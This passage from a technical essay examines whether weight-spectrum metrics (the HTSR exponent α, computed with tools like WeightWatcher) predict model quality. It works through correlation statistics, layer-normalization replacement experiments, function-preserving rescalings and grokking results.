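- The last layer has the smallest weights that achieve this fit.
- The last layer has more input features than outputs.
- The models being compared learned from the same data.

Language models break at least the first and third. They don't fit their training text exactly, and they have one output for each token in the vocabulary, which usually means many more outputs than features. Wilson and colleagues use a second version of the formula for this case, based on the eigenvalues of WWᵀ. They use it to compare models of different widths, though they acknowledge that it doesn't directly allow such comparisons.

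| Models | Number | Benchmark | Rank correlation of score with accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 410 million to 12 billion parameters | 6 | LAMBADA (predicting a passage's last word) | −0.66 |
| Qwen3.5, 2 to 397 billion parameters | 6 | MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU) | −0.77 |
| Image classifiers | Many | ImageNet | −0.71 |

The correlations of −0.66 and −0.77 have the expected sign, since lower scores should mean better models. But with six models, a rank correlation needs a magnitude of about 0.89 to be significant at the 5% level in a two-sided test, and the p-values here are about 0.18 and 0.10. Larger models in a family also tend to be better, so the relevant baseline is a ranking by parameter count, which would probably correlate more strongly with quality than these scores do.

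The score tracked test loss much more closely within single training runs, with correlations of 0.93 to 0.99. But Wilson and colleagues computed r for these runs from the weights at the point where test error was lowest, which requires test data. With r computed from each epoch's own weights, the correlation was poor for the image classifiers. Loss also changes fairly steadily through most of a run, so many properties of the weights would correlate with it. The score didn't correlate with accuracy in vision transformers, or in image classifiers that use dropout (randomly switching off features during training) just before the last layer.

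### Lower exponents with higher loss

Layer normalization rescales each token's activations to a standard size, which helps keep training stable. In *When Does Removing LayerNorm Help?*, Verma (2026) replaced it in GPT-2-style models with Dynamic Tanh, a learned S-shaped function that limits the size of activations. Verma trained models of five sizes on 1 million or 118 million tokens and measured every matrix's α with WeightWatcher.

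| Parameters | Training tokens | Average α, layer normalization | Average α, Dynamic Tanh | Change in validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 million | 1 million | 5.37 | 3.14 | −27.3% |
| 64 million | 118 million | 4.18 | 2.76 | +18.8% |
| 124 million | 1 million | 5.42 | 3.77 | −9.6% |
| 124 million | 118 million | 4.27 | 3.25 | +12.8% |
| 354 million | 1 million | 5.06 | 4.30 | +4.3% |
| 354 million | 118 million | 4.14 | 3.71 | +13.4% |
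| 1.3 billion | 1 million | 6.29 | 5.66 | +2.1% |
| 1.3 billion | 118 million | 5.24 | 4.59 | +10.4% |
| 3.78 billion | 1 million | 6.02 | 6.05 | +1.7% |
| 3.78 billion | 118 million | 5.44 | 4.04 | +27.9% |

Dynamic Tanh lowered the average α in nine of the ten pairs, but the loss improved in only two of those nine. In the last row, 92% of layers had an α below 6 with Dynamic Tanh, compared with 64% with layer normalization, but its loss was 28% worse. Verma's explanation is that capping activations imposes structure on the weights whether or not the model has learned anything useful. The cap helps when a small model would otherwise memorize a tiny data set, but slows learning when there is plenty of data.

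The runs lasted only 5,000 steps, and the α values come from one random seed, while the losses are averaged over three. The +27.9% result is only marginally significant after correction for multiple comparisons, but the pattern across the other rows doesn't depend on it.

The models with layer normalization also show Simpson's paradox. At each of the five sizes, the model trained on more data has a lower α, as HTSR predicts, and where Verma reports both losses, it also has a much lower loss. But when both are trained on 118 million tokens, the 1.3-billion-parameter model has a lower loss than the 64-million-parameter one (3.35 against 3.63) and a higher α (5.24 against 4.18), so α ranks these two models in the wrong order.

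### Changing the weights but not the function

*Data-Free Metrics Don't Work* argues that a measure of quality shouldn't change when the weights change but the network's behavior doesn't. Its first example is a two-layer network, f(x) = W₂·ReLU(W₁x). Multiplying W₁ by 10 and W₂ by 1/10 leaves every output the same, because ReLU(10z) = 10·ReLU(z). This changes each layer's energy and largest eigenvalue by a factor of 100 but leaves its α the same.

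Weighted α does change. Log₁₀ λ_max rises by 2 in the first layer and falls by 2 in the second. If the layers have exponents of 3 and 4, the first layer's contribution rises by 3 × 2 = 6 and the second's falls by 4 × 2 = 8. The average therefore falls by 1, which makes the network look better although it computes exactly the same thing.

Plain α isn't safe from a less uniform change. ReLU acts on each neuron separately, so each neuron can have its own factor. Let W₁ be the matrix with rows (3, −4) and (8, 6), and let W₂ be the identity. Now double the first neuron's input weights and halve its output weights:

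- W₁ becomes the matrix with rows (6, −8) and (8, 6).
- W₂ becomes the matrix with rows (0.5, 0) and (0, 1).

The input (1, 0) originally gave (3, 8). It now gives (6, 8) after the first layer and (3, 8) after the second, and the outputs for all other inputs are also unchanged. But the singular values of W₁ have changed from 10 and 5 to 10 and 10, and those of W₂ from 1 and 1 to 1 and 0.5.

With more neurons, this rescaling can produce any exponent. Suppose W₁ and W₂ are 64 × 64 rotations, so that all their singular values are 1. Multiplying neuron k's input weights by k^(−1/2) and its output weights by k^(1/2) leaves the network's function unchanged, but gives W₁ the spectrum k^(−1/2), a power law with α = 2, which is ideal under HTSR. W₂ then has singular values from 8 down to 1 and a top-half Hill estimate of about 3.5. Using factors of k^(−1) and k instead also preserves the function,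 but gives W₁ α = 1.5, which counts as overfitted under HTSR.

| Change to the weights | Network's output | α of the stored matrices |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply one layer by a constant and divide the next by it | Same | Same |
| Reorder the neurons | Same | Same |
| Rotate a ReLU layer's input to its neurons | Usually different | Same |
| Scale neurons by different factors and undo this in the next layer | Same | Different |
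| Mix the dimensions inside an attention head and undo this in the paired slice | Same | Usually different |

The third row shows the reverse problem, in which α can stay the same even though the function changes. For attention heads, fitting the QK and OV matrices avoids the problem in the last row.

Exact rescaling of this kind is possible in the gated MLPs of Llama-style models but not in GPT-2's MLPs, because scaling a GELU's input doesn't scale its output by the same factor. In a gated MLP, the up-projection's output doesn't go through a nonlinearity before the gate multiplies it, so scaling a row of the up-projection can be undone in the matching column of the down-projection. Zhang and colleagues tested their signatures against uniform scaling and reordering, which cannot change α. Someone who wanted to hide where a model came from could change α by scaling rows by different factors.

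Networks trained in similar ways may still have comparable values of α, because weight decay favors the smallest of the sets of weights that compute the same function. If a neuron's input weights have length a and its output weights length b, multiplying the input weights by c and dividing the output weights by c makes the penalty c²a² + b²/c², which is smallest when the two new lengths are equal. Researchers could make the comparison fairer by giving every neuron equal input and output lengths before fitting α.

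*Data-Free Metrics Don't Work* also tested trained networks by replacing one layer at a time with random weights. In Pythia-1B, the original matrices have an average α of 4.8, and the model correctly predicts 47.7% of the next tokens in a Wikipedia data set. Replacing a single attention output matrix reduced accuracy to 42.4%, and the new matrix had an α of 23, both averaged over layers. Replacing an MLP up-projection reduced accuracy to 32.2%, with an average α of 29. Across GPT-2's layers, the replaced layer's α was almost unrelated to the model's performance (a rank correlation of −0.04).

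Unlike rescaling, this replacement only roughly preserves the function, and a loss of 5 points is not small. The layer's α correctly indicates that the layer is random, but it can't show that the model can partly do without it. Replacing one of Pythia-1B's 64 matrices would also raise the model's average α by only about 0.3, so the experiment provides little evidence about the average.

Another experiment in the paper tested the average by training small networks on handwritten digits with each layer's singular values fixed, so that only the singular directions could learn. Networks with α fixed between 2 and 6, between 10 and 12, and between 18 and 20 all reached around 90% accuracy. Ordinary training reached 96.8%, so fixing the spectrum reduced accuracy, but by about the same amount in all three ranges. The starting spectrum mattered more when the singular values were free to change. Networks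 that started with α between 1 and 3 failed to learn, while those that started above 6 learned well and their α moved towards the usual range.

Random matrices can also have a fitted α in the "good" range by chance. Of 10,000 untrained 512 × 512 matrices, 17% had a fitted α between 2 and 6.

### Family, size and training length

Model family probably explains most of the accuracy of Zhang and colleagues' benchmark estimates, since their method finds similar models. Family can't explain the results for a single series of image classifiers, but depth can. The exponent is unreliable across model sizes, as Verma's models show, partly because the fitted value depends on a matrix's shape and partly because a larger model may need more training steps to move away from its random initialization.

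Training length is the most plausible link between α and model quality. An untrained matrix has a high α by the CSN fit, and training usually lowers it, so α can roughly indicate how much training has changed a matrix. Verma's comparisons within each size, which hold architecture and number of steps fixed, are consistent with this. Such change usually accompanies better quality, but Dynamic Tanh changed the spectrum without improving the model.

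HTSR makes the stronger prediction that quality should fall again once α drops below 2. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* supports this with measurements on the digit network described earlier, trained for 10 million steps. The average α of its two main layers was 4.0 while the network was still memorizing, 2.9 when test accuracy peaked, and 1.1 after accuracy had collapsed. Differences in model family or size can't explain this, because it is one network. Training length alone can't either, because accuracy rose and then fell while α kept falling. However, accuracy peaked at an α of 2.9, above the predicted 2.

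In the same paper, α instead rose above 2 in a small transformer trained on modular arithmetic as its accuracy collapsed. The paper treats α as a secondary signal for both this transformer and the digit network. Its main signal is very large eigenvalues that remain after a matrix's entries are shuffled. These indicate that the matrix has a few extreme weights.

Yang and colleagues come closest to separating these influences, because they deliberately varied data, size and training settings across 360 transformers. A stricter test would train many models with the same architecture, size, data and number of steps, and vary only settings such as the learning rate. If α still predicted how these models rank by test loss, and did so better than the magnitude of the weights, it would be measuring something beyond family, size and training length.
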